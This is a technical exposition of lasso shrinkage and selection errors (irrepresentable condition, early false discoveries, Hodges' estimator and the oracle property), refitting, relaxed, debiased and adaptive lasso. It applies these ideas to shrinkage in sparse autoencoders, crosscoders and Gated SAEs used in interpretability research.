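Let S be the true support and s the signs of the true coefficients. If the lasso selects exactly S with the right signs, the shrinkage formula for correlated predictors gives the residual

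y − Xβ̂ = λX_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹s.

An irrelevant predictor Xⱼ stays out only if its inner product with this residual is at most λ in size. Dividing by λ removes the penalty strength from the requirement altogether. With a strict inequality, it reads

|XⱼᵀX_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹s| < 1 for every j outside S.

Zhao and Yu named this the *irrepresentable condition* in 2006. It requires that when we regress an irrelevant predictor on the relevant ones and flip the sign of each coefficient whose counterpart in β is negative, the coefficients sum to a number strictly between −1 and 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann make essentially the same assumption, which they call "neighbourhood stability", but they require the sum's absolute value to stay a fixed margin below 1 and show that they cannot relax this assumption.

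The three correlated predictors from the previous section violate the condition if the first one, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, is irrelevant. Suppose the true coefficients are 0, 2 and 2. Regressing the first predictor on the others gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. With λ = 0.5 and no noise, the lasso returns about 0.36, 1.29 and 1.29. Lowering λ shrinks the false coefficient but never removes it, because it is proportional to λ while all three predictors are in the model. If the true coefficients are instead 0, 2 and −2, the sum is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the first predictor stays out. Whether the lasso selects the right predictors therefore depends on the signs of the true coefficients as well as the correlations, and nobody knows those signs in advance.

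*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) showed that the lasso can select irrelevant predictors early on its path even when the predictors are nearly uncorrelated, unless very few coefficients are nonzero. In the paper's setting, the entries of X are independent normal variables, so the predictors are independent of each other and the correlations in any sample are small. The number of observations n and the number of predictors p grow in a fixed ratio, and a fixed fraction of the coefficients is nonzero. The result depends mainly on this last assumption, called *linear sparsity*.

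The theorem relates the true positive proportion, which is the share of relevant predictors that the lasso selects, to the false discovery proportion, which is the share of its selections that are irrelevant. Su and colleagues derive a curve that depends only on n/p and the fraction of nonzero coefficients, and gives a positive false discovery proportion for every positive true positive proportion. With probability tending to one, no lasso solution falls below this curve by more than an arbitrarily small margin, at any λ above an arbitrarily small constant. Choosing λ from the data or having larger coefficients doesn't get the lasso below the curve, which is the same even without noise.

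In one simulation with 1,010 observations and 1,000 predictors, 200 predictors had a coefficient of 4 and the other 800 were irrelevant. The noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ranking the predictors by their least-squares coefficients puts all 200 relevant ones first with probability close to 1. As λ fell from a high value, the lasso selected on average only 32 relevant predictors before it selected an irrelevant one. By the time it had selected all 200, about 15% of its selections were false.

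Su and colleagues attribute this to "shrinkage noise", whose size can be estimated with a rough calculation. Suppose the lasso has selected k relevant predictors and shrunk all of them. This leaves an unexplained remainder, λX_S(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹s, whose squared length averages about λ²kn/(n − k) for random columns. An irrelevant column points in a random direction, so its inner product with the remainder is roughly normal with standard deviation λ√(k/(n − k)). The lasso tends to select the column if this inner product exceeds λ in absolute value. As before, λ cancels, so the chance of selection doesn't depend on it. For k = 200 and n = 1,010, the standard deviation is 0.5λ, so about 4.4% of the 800 irrelevant predictors, or 35, should be selected. That would make 15% of all selections false, the same share as in the simulation.

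The same calculation explains why very sparse problems are easier. Su and colleagues also simulated a problem with 250 observations and 1,000 coefficients, 18 of them nonzero. The standard deviation in this case is 0.28λ, and the expected number of false selections without noise is about a third. Recovery was perfect in 75% of the noiseless runs. With noise, an average of 13.4% of the selections were false once all 18 relevant predictors had been selected, even though their coefficients were about nine times the noise level. This result doesn't contradict earlier theorems guaranteeing perfect recovery, because those apply as the fraction of nonzero coefficients goes to zero, but the theorems may be less informative about problems of ordinary size than they appear.

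In theory, the L0 penalty avoids this problem. Su and colleagues prove that when the nonzero coefficients are equal and number fewer than n, some penalty strength brings the false discovery proportion to zero and the true positive proportion to one as the coefficients grow. They expect the same of well-tuned penalties that shrink large coefficients less. But avoiding shrinkage is not enough. Ranking predictors by their separate inner products with y involves no penalty, yet it fails in the same way as the lasso because each inner product contains chance contributions from all the other relevant predictors.

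### The oracle property and Hodges' estimator

If shrinkage causes both the bias and the false selections, a natural goal is an estimator that selects the right predictors without shrinking their coefficients. Statisticians usually formalize this goal as the *oracle property*. *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) traces the term to work by Fan and Li in 2001. As the sample grows, an estimator with this property sets the truly zero coefficients to zero with probability tending to one. Its estimates of the nonzero coefficients also have the same limiting distribution as those of an oracle, meaning someone who applies the same method knowing which coefficients are nonzero. Fan and Li conjectured that the lasso lacks this property. The adaptive lasso, a later modification, has it under suitable tuning.

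Leeb and Pötscher consider the promise "too good to be true", and argue from an old example by Joseph Hodges. The example has n observations with unknown mean μ and variance 1, so their average ȳ has a standard deviation of 1/√n. Hodges' estimator applies a hard threshold to ȳ. It equals ȳ if |ȳ| is greater than n^(−1/4) and 0 otherwise. The threshold falls as n grows, but more slowly than the standard deviation of ȳ. If μ = 0, |ȳ| eventually falls far below the threshold and the estimate is exactly 0. If μ is any other fixed number, the threshold eventually falls well below |μ| and the estimate is ȳ. Hodges' estimator therefore has the oracle property.

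Suppose n = 10,000, so the threshold is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If μ is 0.05, five standard deviations from zero, the estimate is almost always 0 and the mean squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is 25 times the plain average's 0.0001. With 100 million observations, the estimator is close to perfect at μ = 0.05, but the threshold is now 0.01, and at μ = 0.005 the error is 2,500 times that of the average. More data moves the bad region closer to zero and makes the error there larger relative to that of the average. The oracle property doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a fixed μ as n grows, and every nonzero μ eventually falls outside the bad region.

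Hard thresholding shares this problem with every estimator that finds the zero coefficients with probability tending to one. Leeb and Pötscher prove that the largest mean squared error of any such estimator over all possible β, multiplied by n, grows without limit as n increases, while the same quantity stays bounded for least squares. The argument compares β = 0 with a vector whose entries are some fixed multiple of 1/√n. Data from the two are too similar for any method to tell them apart with certainty, even in the limit. An estimator that returns exactly 0 in the first case with probability tending to one must therefore also return 0 in the second with probability tending to one. Its scaled error there is the squared size of the multiple, which can be arbitrarily large.

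The bad cases include vectors with many exact zeros and one small nonzero entry, where one would expect a sparse method to help most. The theorem also covers the lasso if λ is large enough to exclude every irrelevant predictor in the limit. The bad cases therefore result from requiring certainty about zeros, whether or not the method shrinks the remaining coefficients. Leeb and Pötscher simulated SCAD, the penalty that Fan and Li proposed, and report that when they tuned it to find zeros, its worst-case error relative to maximum likelihood grew with the sample size. They add that Fan and Li had simulated only one β, which happened to suit SCAD.

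The oracle property is also less distinctive than its name suggests. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) defines "oracle Hodges' estimators" that start from ordinary least squares or maximum likelihood estimates and have the property too. The property is informative about coefficients that are clearly nonzero given the amount of data, but it guarantees very little about weak coefficients, for which the risk table is a better guide.

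### Latents that only seemed unique to a chat model

In interpretability research, the finding is often the support itself (which values are nonzero), so an error in selection can matter more than an error in size. For example, researchers can compare a language model before and after chat-tuning with a *crosscoder*, a variant of the SAE that takes the activations of both models as input. Each latent has one activation f, shared by the two models, and a separate decoder vector for each model. If the base model's vector has length zero and the chat model's doesn't, the latent looks like a concept that chat-tuning introduced. Lindsey and colleagues proposed this use in 2024 and reported such latents.

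Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, argue that the L1 penalty can produce them artificially. The penalty on one latent is

λf(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where d_base and d_chat are its decoder vectors. Their first mechanism, *complete shrinkage*, is soft thresholding taken to zero. Suppose a concept always appears with strength 4 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, with λ = 1 and the squared error halved as usual. The penalty lowers the chat contribution from 4 to 3 and removes the base contribution altogether. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

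Their second mechanism, *latent decoupling*, has more to do with what L1 measures than with shrinkage bias. A concept that both models share can be represented by a single latent with two decoder vectors, or by two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for both arrangements because it adds up the contributions and doesn't count latents. A penalty on the number of active latents would be lower for the single latent.

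To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on middle-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and its chat version. Judging by the length of the decoder vectors, 3,176 latents were exclusive to the chat model. For each one, they used least squares to measure how much the latent's chat direction, multiplied by its activation, could explain in the base model relative to the chat model. They did this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. A latent that explains much of the missed part in the base model suggests complete shrinkage, and one that explains much of the base reconstruction suggests decoupling. Most of the 3,176 latents showed at least one of these two signs.

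A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations in a batch and doesn't penalize their size. Minder and colleagues gave both crosscoders an average of 100 active latents. With BatchTopK, most of the seemingly exclusive latents passed both tests. This comparison can't separate the effects of the two mechanisms, because BatchTopK both removes the shrinkage and makes latents compete to stay active.

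They also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. For BatchTopK, they split the 3,176 latents that looked most exclusive by decoder length into two halves. The more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine response tokens they measured, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more exclusive did about as well as the other half, or worse.

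But when Minder and colleagues added all latents, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, about 78%. When they ranked the L1 latents by the least-squares tests instead of by decoder length, the top half nearly matched its BatchTopK counterpart. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models, but its decoder lengths were misleading about which latents carried it. They worked mainly with the middle layers of small models, so the share of spurious latents may differ elsewhere. They also can't distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from an older one that now responds to different inputs, with either training method.

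## Estimating the coefficients again after selection

One way to avoid the lasso's conflict between selection and estimation is to use the lasso only to select coefficients, then estimate those coefficients again with a weaker penalty or none. This second step is called *refitting*.

### Least squares on the selected predictors

In the simplest version, one runs the lasso, notes its support S, discards its coefficients and applies ordinary least squares to the selected columns:

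β̃_S = (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_Sᵀy,

with zeros outside S. This is the first of the two terms in the lasso formula for correlated predictors. Refitting drops the second term, the one that does the shrinking. Efron and colleagues suggested such a scheme in 2004 as the LARS-OLS hybrid. LARS (least angle regression) is an algorithm that, with a small modification, computes the lasso solutions for all values of λ, and OLS is ordinary least squares.

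In the running example with λ = 1, the lasso keeps all three predictors and returns 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Refitting returns 1.5, 2.5 and 4. With orthogonal columns, refitting is the same as hard thresholding at λ, so the risks calculated earlier for hard thresholding also apply to refitting.

Refitting helps most when the lasso's two tasks conflict, as in the earlier example where the coefficient of 1.5 belongs to an irrelevant predictor and the other two are correct. Setting λ = 1.5 is just enough to exclude that predictor, and refitting then gives 0, 2.5 and 4, which are the true values.

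### When the selection is wrong

Often no value of λ makes the lasso select all the relevant predictors and none of the irrelevant ones, so refitting starts from the wrong set. *Trust, but verify* (Lederer, 2013) examines the benefits and pitfalls of refitting in high dimensions. The pitfalls come from two kinds of selection error: including irrelevant predictors and omitting relevant ones.

One possible mistake in selection is including an irrelevant predictor. Such a predictor often gets in because it happens to correlate with the noise, and least squares treats that correlation as a real effect. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, λ is 3.7, and an irrelevant predictor, orthogonal to the others, has an inner product of 3.8 with the response by chance. The lasso gives it a coefficient of 0.1, which does little damage, but refitting by least squares raises the coefficient to 3.8.

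The other error is missing a relevant predictor. The second step then estimates a misspecified model, as *High Dimensional Sparse Econometric Models* (2011) points out. Take two predictors with a correlation of 0.6 and true coefficients of 4 and 0.5, no noise, and λ = 1. The lasso drops the weaker predictor and gives the stronger one a coefficient of 3.3. Refitting raises this to 4.3, above the true value of 4, because the coefficient now includes part of the dropped predictor's effect. The refitted model still predicts much better than the lasso, with a squared prediction error of 0.16 compared with 1.16.

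Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, prove that this is no accident. Let s be the number of relevant predictors and σ the standard deviation of the noise, and measure error as the root mean squared distance between the fitted responses and the true, noise-free ones. An oracle who knew the support would have an error of about σ√(s/n). The lasso's error is of order σ√(s log p / n), so not knowing the support costs a factor of √(log p), which is about 2.5 for 500 predictors. The error after refitting depends on how well the lasso selected:

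| What the lasso selected | Order of the error after refitting |
|---|---|
| Any support, with some relevant predictors possibly missing | σ√(s log p / n), as for the lasso |
| All relevant predictors and, relative to s, a vanishing number of irrelevant ones | Smaller than for the lasso |
| Exactly the relevant predictors | σ√(s/n), as for the oracle |

A simple comparison explains much of the guarantee in the first row. The lasso solution is a combination of the selected columns, and least squares gives the combination that fits the data best. The refitted model therefore fits the data at least as well as the lasso did, whichever predictors are missing from the support. The missing predictors also tend to be those with small coefficients.

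Refitting can still fit noise, and this danger grows with the number of irrelevant predictors selected. Belloni and Chernozhukov show that for many common designs, this number is at most a constant multiple of s. They assume a λ larger than the inner product of the noise with any column, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a λ chosen by cross-validation, which tends to be smaller. The guarantee also concerns only orders of magnitude, so refitting could still do worse than the lasso by a constant factor on a particular dataset.

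The last row of the table describes a rare case. Belloni and Chernozhukov's conditions for it include nearly orthogonal predictors and true coefficients well separated from zero, and even then one may have to delete the smallest lasso coefficients first.

Deleting small coefficients before refitting can also help when selection is imperfect. Belloni and Chernozhukov propose a rule that deletes as many coefficients as possible while preserving at least half of the improvement in fit that refitting without deletion would bring. They tested it on datasets with 100 observations and 500 predictors, where every pair of predictors had a correlation of ½. Five predictors mattered, all with equal coefficients. When these coefficients were very small, all methods did about equally well. At intermediate sizes, refitting clearly beat the lasso, with or without deletion. When the coefficients were large,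 refitting after deletion did best.

### The relaxed lasso

Full refitting removes all of the shrinkage, including the part that protects against noise. The *relaxed lasso* (Meinshausen, 2007) keeps an adjustable amount of shrinkage. It runs the lasso with penalty strength λ, then again on only the selected columns with penalty φλ, where φ lies between 0 and 1. Setting φ = 1 gives the ordinary lasso, and letting φ go to 0 gives full refitting. Meinshausen proposed it because the lasso converges slowly when the number of predictors grows fast with the sample size, and because it selects many noise variables when cross-validation chooses the penalty.

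For orthogonal columns, a least-squares coefficient a becomes

b = sign(a) · (|a| − φλ) if |a| > λ, and b = 0 otherwise.

The threshold stays at λ but the amount subtracted falls to φλ, so lowering φ moves the rule from soft to hard thresholding. In the running example with φ = 0.5, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 3.5, halfway between the lasso and least-squares estimates.

The best amount of relaxation depends on how many coefficients are selected only because of noise. With λ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, a coefficient far from zero has a mean squared error of 2 under the lasso, 1.25 with φ = 0.5 and 1 after full refitting. For a coefficient whose true value is zero, the ranking is reversed, and the corresponding errors are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80. Of the three, φ = 0.5 has the lowest total error when there are one to three zeros for every large coefficient, and the lasso has the lowest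 when there are more.

However, that comparison fixes λ at 1, and the main advantage of a second tuning parameter is that λ no longer has to balance excluding noise against shrinking large coefficients. With full refitting, a strict threshold such as 3.7 excludes nearly all the noise without affecting very large coefficients, although those near the threshold remain a problem.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, use a simpler version that averages the lasso solution and the refitted one:

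φβ̂ + (1 − φ)β̃.

(They write γ for φ.) This multiplies the shrinkage term in the formula for correlated predictors by φ and changes nothing else. The result is the same as Meinshausen's if the columns are orthogonal, or if they are correlated but no selected coefficient reaches zero while the penalty falls from λ to φλ.

The two versions can differ when the lasso has changed a coefficient's sign, as in the earlier example with least-squares coefficients of −0.1, 2 and 2. At λ = 0.5, the lasso gives 0.26, 1.29 and 1.29. With φ = 0.1, averaging the lasso and least-squares estimates gives about −0.06, 1.93 and 1.93. Running the lasso again with a penalty of 0.05 gives 0, 1.89 and 1.89, because the first coefficient stays at zero for a range of penalties as it changes from positive to negative. Meinshausen's version can therefore drop more predictors in the second step, whereas averaging keeps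 them all unless the two estimates cancel.

Averaging needs only one extra least-squares fit for each support, after which each value of φ takes almost no computation. It is also the version in glmnet, a widely used R package for the lasso. glmnet's *The Relaxed Lasso* warns that the software ends the sequence of refitted models early when the number of selected variables gets too close to the sample size. With as many independent columns as observations, least squares reproduces the response exactly, including its noise.

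Hastie and colleagues also describe the drawback of refitting using *effective degrees of freedom*, which measure how closely the fitted values follow the observed ones. For least squares on predictors chosen in advance, the effective degrees of freedom equal the number of predictors. Searching the data for predictors normally raises them, because a predictor that looks good by chance is more likely to be chosen. The lasso is unusual in that its shrinkage offsets this increase, so its effective degrees of freedom equal the average number of predictors it selects.

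For example, an orthogonal column of pure noise has a 32% chance of being selected at λ = 1. It uses 0.32 degrees of freedom under the lasso, 0.56 with φ = 0.5, and 0.80 after full refitting. In an example with 70 observations and 30 predictors, Hastie and colleagues found that even full refitting used fewer degrees of freedom than best subset selection, which searches many more subsets of the predictors.

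### Who wins at which signal strength

Hastie and colleagues also ran the best-known comparison of these methods, in reply to simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues in which best subset selection had consistently beaten the lasso. Much of the disagreement was about the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), the variance of the true signal divided by the variance of the noise. At an SNR of r, even a perfect model explains only r/(1 + r) of the variance in the response. Bertsimas and colleagues had used ratios from about 2 to 10. Hastie and colleagues considered this unrealistic because a model can explain 86% of the variance at an SNR of 6, while 20% may be more typical of noisy observational data. They used ten values from 0.05 to 6.

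They combined these with four problem sizes:

- 100 observations, 10 predictors, 5 of them relevant;
- 500 observations, 100 predictors, 5 relevant;
- 50 observations, 1,000 predictors, 5 relevant;
- 100 observations, 1,000 predictors, 10 relevant.

They also varied the correlation between neighbouring predictors (0, 0.35 or 0.7) and used four patterns of coefficients, including one that decayed gradually with no coefficient exactly zero. For each combination they generated ten datasets and tuned every method on a separate validation set of the same size. They compared the lasso, the averaged relaxed lasso, best subset selection and forward stepwise selection, which repeatedly adds the predictor that most improves the fit.

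The lasso beat best subset selection when the signal was weak and lost when it was strong. With neighbouring predictors correlated at 0.35 and five equal coefficients, the two methods performed equally well at an SNR of about 1.22 in the smallest problem and 0.42 in the one with 500 observations. In the problems with 1,000 predictors, there was often no such crossover below an SNR of 6. The relaxed lasso matched or beat every other method in nearly all cases. Choosing φ by validation kept the shrinkage when the signal was weak and removed it when the signal was strong. With 1,000 predictors and a strong signal, the relaxed lasso was clearly better than both the lasso and best subset selection.

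The number of selected predictors supports the explanation that a single λ forces a compromise. In the two smaller problems, the lasso consistently selected far more predictors than the other methods, because its sparser solutions shrank the coefficients too much to predict well. The relaxed lasso's models were about as sparse as those from best subset selection, except when the signal was weak.

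Some of these wins deserve caution because best subset selection had only three minutes for each subset size and might have done better with more time. With 1,000 predictors, the solver proved that it had found the best subset for fewer than two of the 50 sizes on average. Fitting the relaxed lasso for 1,000 combinations of λ and φ took about a hundredth to a fiftieth of a second. The methods also differed little in the share of variance they explained, which led Hastie and colleagues to favour whichever is easy to compute. The published version, *Best Subset, Forward Stepwise or Lasso* (2020), still names the relaxed lasso the overall winner but describes it as "nearly" level with best subset selection at high SNR, where the earlier version described them as level.

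Later work mostly agrees, except on problems with many predictors and a weak signal. In the simulations of *Lassoed Boosting and Linear Prediction in the Equities Market* (2021), the relaxed lasso could beat the ordinary lasso on small and medium problems with weak signals, but seemed to do worse when there were many predictors. In that case, the lasso methods could barely find a single relevant predictor and predicted worse than a model with no predictors. A plausible reason is that φ must be estimated from the data, and the estimate is poor when there is almost no signal. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still uses the relaxed lasso as its main bias-corrected benchmark, because extensive comparisons had found it as good as or better than MCP, a penalty that flattens out for large coefficients.

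Hastie and colleagues compared the methods on prediction, not on whether they found the right support, and they say that measuring support might give different results. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) argues that it would, because the relaxed lasso can only use predictors that the lasso selected and so inherits the lasso's known weaknesses at selection. It proposes a best-subset search instead, with shrinkage added to cope with noise. The objection is sound, but it applies less strongly to the relaxed lasso than to refitting at the λ that predicts best for the lasso, because the relaxed lasso's second tuning parameter lets λ rise to a value that selects better. This doesn't help when no λ gives the right support, as with the three correlated predictors that violate the irrepresentable condition.

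### The debiased lasso

The usual 95% confidence intervals from a least-squares refit aren't trustworthy, because they assume that someone chose the predictors before seeing the data. The irrelevant predictor with a chance inner product of 3.8 would get an interval from about 1.8 to 5.8, which excludes zero. Every other irrelevant predictor that passed a threshold of 3.7 would also get an interval that excludes zero, because its estimate would have to be far from zero to pass.

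The *debiased lasso* addresses this problem. Zhang and Zhang, Javanmard and Montanari, and van de Geer and colleagues all published versions in 2014. They start from the lasso solution β̂ and add a correction computed from the residual:

b = β̂ + MXᵀ(y − Xβ̂),

where M is an approximate inverse of XᵀX. With orthogonal columns, M is the identity matrix. The inner product of each selected column with the residual is λ times the sign of its coefficient, so the correction adds back exactly what the penalty took away, and the running example returns to 1.5, 2.5 and 4. But the correction also applies to predictors that the lasso left out. One with a least-squares coefficient of 0.3 has a lasso coefficient of 0 and a debiased coefficient of 0.3. The debiased lasso thus gives up sparsity, and with it the selection.

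When XᵀX has an exact inverse, using it for M gives ordinary least squares, whatever β̂ was. The method is therefore interesting mainly when there are more predictors than observations and no exact inverse exists. Substituting y = Xβ + ε shows what happens then:

b − β = MXᵀε + (I − MXᵀX)(β̂ − β).

The first term is noise whose distribution is known except for its variance, which one can estimate. The second term is the remaining bias, and none of its entries can exceed the largest entry of I − MXᵀX times the L1 norm of the lasso's error. If both factors are small enough, the noise dominates, and one can compute an ordinary confidence interval for each coefficient without assuming that the lasso found the right support.

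The versions differ in how they construct M. Zhang and Zhang, like van de Geer and colleagues, use lasso regressions of each predictor on all the others. Javanmard and Montanari solve an optimisation problem that keeps the noise term small while limiting the entries of I − MXᵀX. The theory typically requires the number of relevant predictors to be small compared with √n/log p, which is a stricter condition than the lasso needs to predict well.

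Applying this method directly to a sparse autoencoder would give nearly every latent a nonzero value on every token, whereas interpretability researchers want a code with only a few active latents.

### Fine-tuning a sparse autoencoder without the penalty

Refitting carries over more naturally to SAEs. The encoder decides which latents are active, so one can train with the L1 penalty, freeze the encoder to preserve the selection, and continue training other parameters on the reconstruction error alone. The researchers who measured shrinkage in SAEs for the six layers of Pythia-70m tried this on the same SAEs. They multiplied each latent's activation zᵢ by a learned factor sᵢ before the decoder and trained without the penalty for up to 100 million tokens, though most variants had converged after 20 to 30 million.

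They measured how much each variant reduced squared reconstruction error and how much it improved *perplexity*, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's own activations, and the table shows how much of that rise each variant removed, averaged over the layers.

| Parameters trained without the penalty | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in the perplexity gap |
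|---|---|---|
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder offsets | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors and the whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

Continuing the original training for the same number of tokens, with the penalty still applied, reduced the two by only 0.2% and 0.5%, so the gains don't come from longer training. The gains are still modest, because most of the reconstruction error remained even though the average length of the reconstructions moved much closer to that of the inputs. Retraining the decoder hardly changed the directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between old and new decoder vectors.

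One reason for the modest gains is that a scale factor for each latent has the same weakness as dividing all activations by γ, because multiplication can't undo a constant loss. Suppose a latent's true values on two tokens are 1 and 4, and the penalty has lowered them to 0.5 and 3.5. The single factor that brings the pair closest to the truth is

(0.5 × 1 + 3.5 × 4) / (0.5² + 3.5²) = 14.5/12.5 = 1.16,

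which gives 0.58 and 4.06. The strong activation is now slightly too large, and the weak one has recovered only 0.08 of the missing 0.5. Least squares favours the strong activation because a change of factor moves it more.

Adding 0.5 to both values would restore them exactly, and raising the encoder's offset could in principle do this. But the ReLU comes after the offset, so raising the offset also activates the latent on tokens where the penalty had kept it at zero. This is probably why every variant that trained encoder parameters, even the offsets alone, made the codes much less sparse. Without a penalty, nothing in the training objective discouraged additional active latents.

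The learned corrections in layer 5, which the researchers studied most closely, only partly fit the theory. If the penalty subtracts a constant, weaker latents should need larger correction factors, and they did, with a correlation of −0.71 between a latent's factor and the logarithm of its average strength. The absolute increase should not depend on strength, and here the correlation was close to zero, at −0.08, but it rose to 0.38 when the researchers controlled for how often a latent was active. Frequent latents also received larger corrections than rare ones, although frequency should have no effect according to the one-feature calculation.

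### Refitting every input separately

A learned scale factor is also only a loose counterpart of refitting, because it is the same for all tokens. Refitting computes new coefficients for each dataset, and in an SAE each token is a separate dataset.

Gao and colleagues test the closer equivalent. They run the encoder on an input, record which latents are active, and then search for the values of those latents that best reconstruct that input with the decoder fixed. The other latents stay at zero, and the active ones can't become negative. Apart from that last constraint, this is least squares on the selected columns, done separately for each token. They use it to diagnose shrinkage, since the refitted values should be larger on average if the penalty has made activations too small.

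Refitting shifted activations upward in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty. In TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents and have no L1 penalty, it moved activations up and down about equally, and by smaller amounts. Both types have an encoder, so a general flaw of SAE encoders is unlikely to explain the upward shift.

Refitting also noticeably lowered the reconstruction error and the language model's loss in both L1-trained and TopK SAEs. The TopK result suggests that part of this benefit comes from correcting some of the encoder's approximation errors rather than from undoing shrinkage. The improvement in L1-trained SAEs therefore doesn't measure the harm from shrinkage alone.

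Even with refitted activations, the L1-trained SAEs performed worse than TopK SAEs. Refitting keeps the same active latents and the same dictionary, so at least one of these must be worse after training with the L1 penalty. In regression, only the choice of variables could be worse, because the columns of X are part of the data.

### Separating selection and estimation during training

The *Gated SAE* of Rajamanoharan and colleagues builds the separation into the network from the start, so that the dictionary can also benefit. Its encoder computes two numbers for each latent. The *gate* determines whether the latent is active, and the *magnitude* determines its value if it is:

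zᵢ = magnitudeᵢ if gateᵢ > 0, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise,

where a ReLU keeps the magnitude from being negative. Both numbers use the same encoder direction for a given latent but have their own scale and offset, which adds few parameters. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate value.

Suppose a token has inner products of 0.6, 1.5, 2.5 and 4 with four orthogonal decoder columns, and the penalty corresponds to λ = 1. The ideal gate values are −0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The first latent stays off, and the other three turn on with magnitudes of 1.5, 2.5 and 4. The penalty shrinks the gate values as it shrinks lasso coefficients, but only their signs affect the output. As in least squares after the lasso, the penalized step selects which terms to use, and their sizes are estimated without the penalty.

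Training such a network takes an extra step because the final output depends on a gate only through an on-off switch. The switch's slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the reconstruction error gives no gradient for adjusting the gate. With only the penalty to train them, all the gates would close. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add a second reconstruction error, which uses the positive gate values themselves as the code. This trains the gate on nearly the ordinary SAE objective, including the penalty and the shrinkage it causes. The second error doesn't change the decoder, which learns only from reconstructions that use the magnitudes. Performance fell when they lifted this restriction.

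In tests on a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for comparable reconstruction quality, measured by how well the language model still predicted text when reconstructions replaced its activations. Because a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation to train, the standard SAEs had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The relative reconstruction bias γ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs and below 1 for standard ones, where it fell further as the penalty increased. In a blinded comparison, human raters found the latents of the two types about equally interpretable, with a slight advantage for Gated SAEs that could be due to chance.

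Removing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement over the standard SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained standard SAE for the one-layer model, froze its encoder directions, decoder directions and selection of latents, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. Unlike a scale factor alone, this can undo a constant reduction in magnitude without activating more latents. It removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. They conclude that the Gated SAE benefits mainly from better encoder and decoder directions, which correcting the magnitudes after training cannot provide.

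They also mention that part of the gap may come from the many weakly active latents that standard SAEs tend to have, which count towards the total but add little to the reconstruction. Simply deleting these after training might narrow the gap.

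## Penalising large coefficients less: the adaptive lasso

Refitting and the Gated SAE both estimate sizes in a step that the penalty doesn't affect. The adaptive lasso keeps the penalty in the final fit but gives each coefficient its own penalty strength, low for coefficients that look large and high for those that look close to zero.

### A first estimate, then a weighted lasso

Zou proposed the method in 2006. The first step estimates every coefficient, usually by least squares. The second step solves a lasso in which these first estimates β̂ⱼ set the weights:

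minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|, with wⱼ = 1/|β̂ⱼ|^γ.

The exponent γ is positive, and statisticians can choose it together with λ by cross-validation. With γ = 1, a first estimate of 4 gets a weight of ¼, and one of 0.1 gets a weight of 10.

The weights are fixed before the second step, so that step is still convex, and ordinary lasso software can solve it. One divides each column of X by its weight, runs the lasso, and divides each resulting coefficient by its column's weight. If the predictors are strongly correlated, least squares gives unstable weights, so Zou suggests replacing it with ridge regression in the first step. He also suggests this when there are more predictors than observations, but leaves the theory for that case open.

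The weights can correct the false selections that shrinkage causes. In the earlier example, the first predictor is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two relevant ones. Suppose noise makes the least-squares coefficients 0.2, 2 and 2. With λ = 0.5, the lasso returns about 0.56, 1.29 and 1.29, enlarging the false coefficient. With the same λ and γ = 1, the adaptive lasso has weights of 5, 0.5 and 0.5 and returns 0, 1.87 and 1.87. The first predictor drops out because its penalty is ten times larger than the others' and because the relevant coefficients shrink less, which leaves less of the signal for it to fit.

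Zou proves that the adaptive lasso has the oracle property, meaning that in large samples it selects the right predictors and estimates their coefficients as well as least squares on the true support. In his setting, the number of predictors stays fixed as the number of observations n grows, and XᵀX/n approaches an invertible matrix. (The columns therefore get longer as n grows, instead of having unit length.) The first estimates must have errors of order 1/√n, as least squares does. The penalty strength must satisfy

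λ/√n → 0 and λ·n^((γ−1)/2) → ∞.

For γ = 1, this means that λ grows without limit but more slowly than √n.

Both conditions come from comparing the penalty with the inner product of a column and the noise, which is of order √n. A relevant predictor's weight converges to a constant, so the first condition makes its penalty negligible next to √n. An irrelevant predictor's first estimate is of order 1/√n, so its weight is of order n^(γ/2), and the second condition makes its penalty λn^(γ/2) grow faster than √n. The first estimates can converge more slowly, at a rate of 1/aₙ for some aₙ that grows without limit, if the second condition is replaced by aₙ^γ·λ/√n → ∞.

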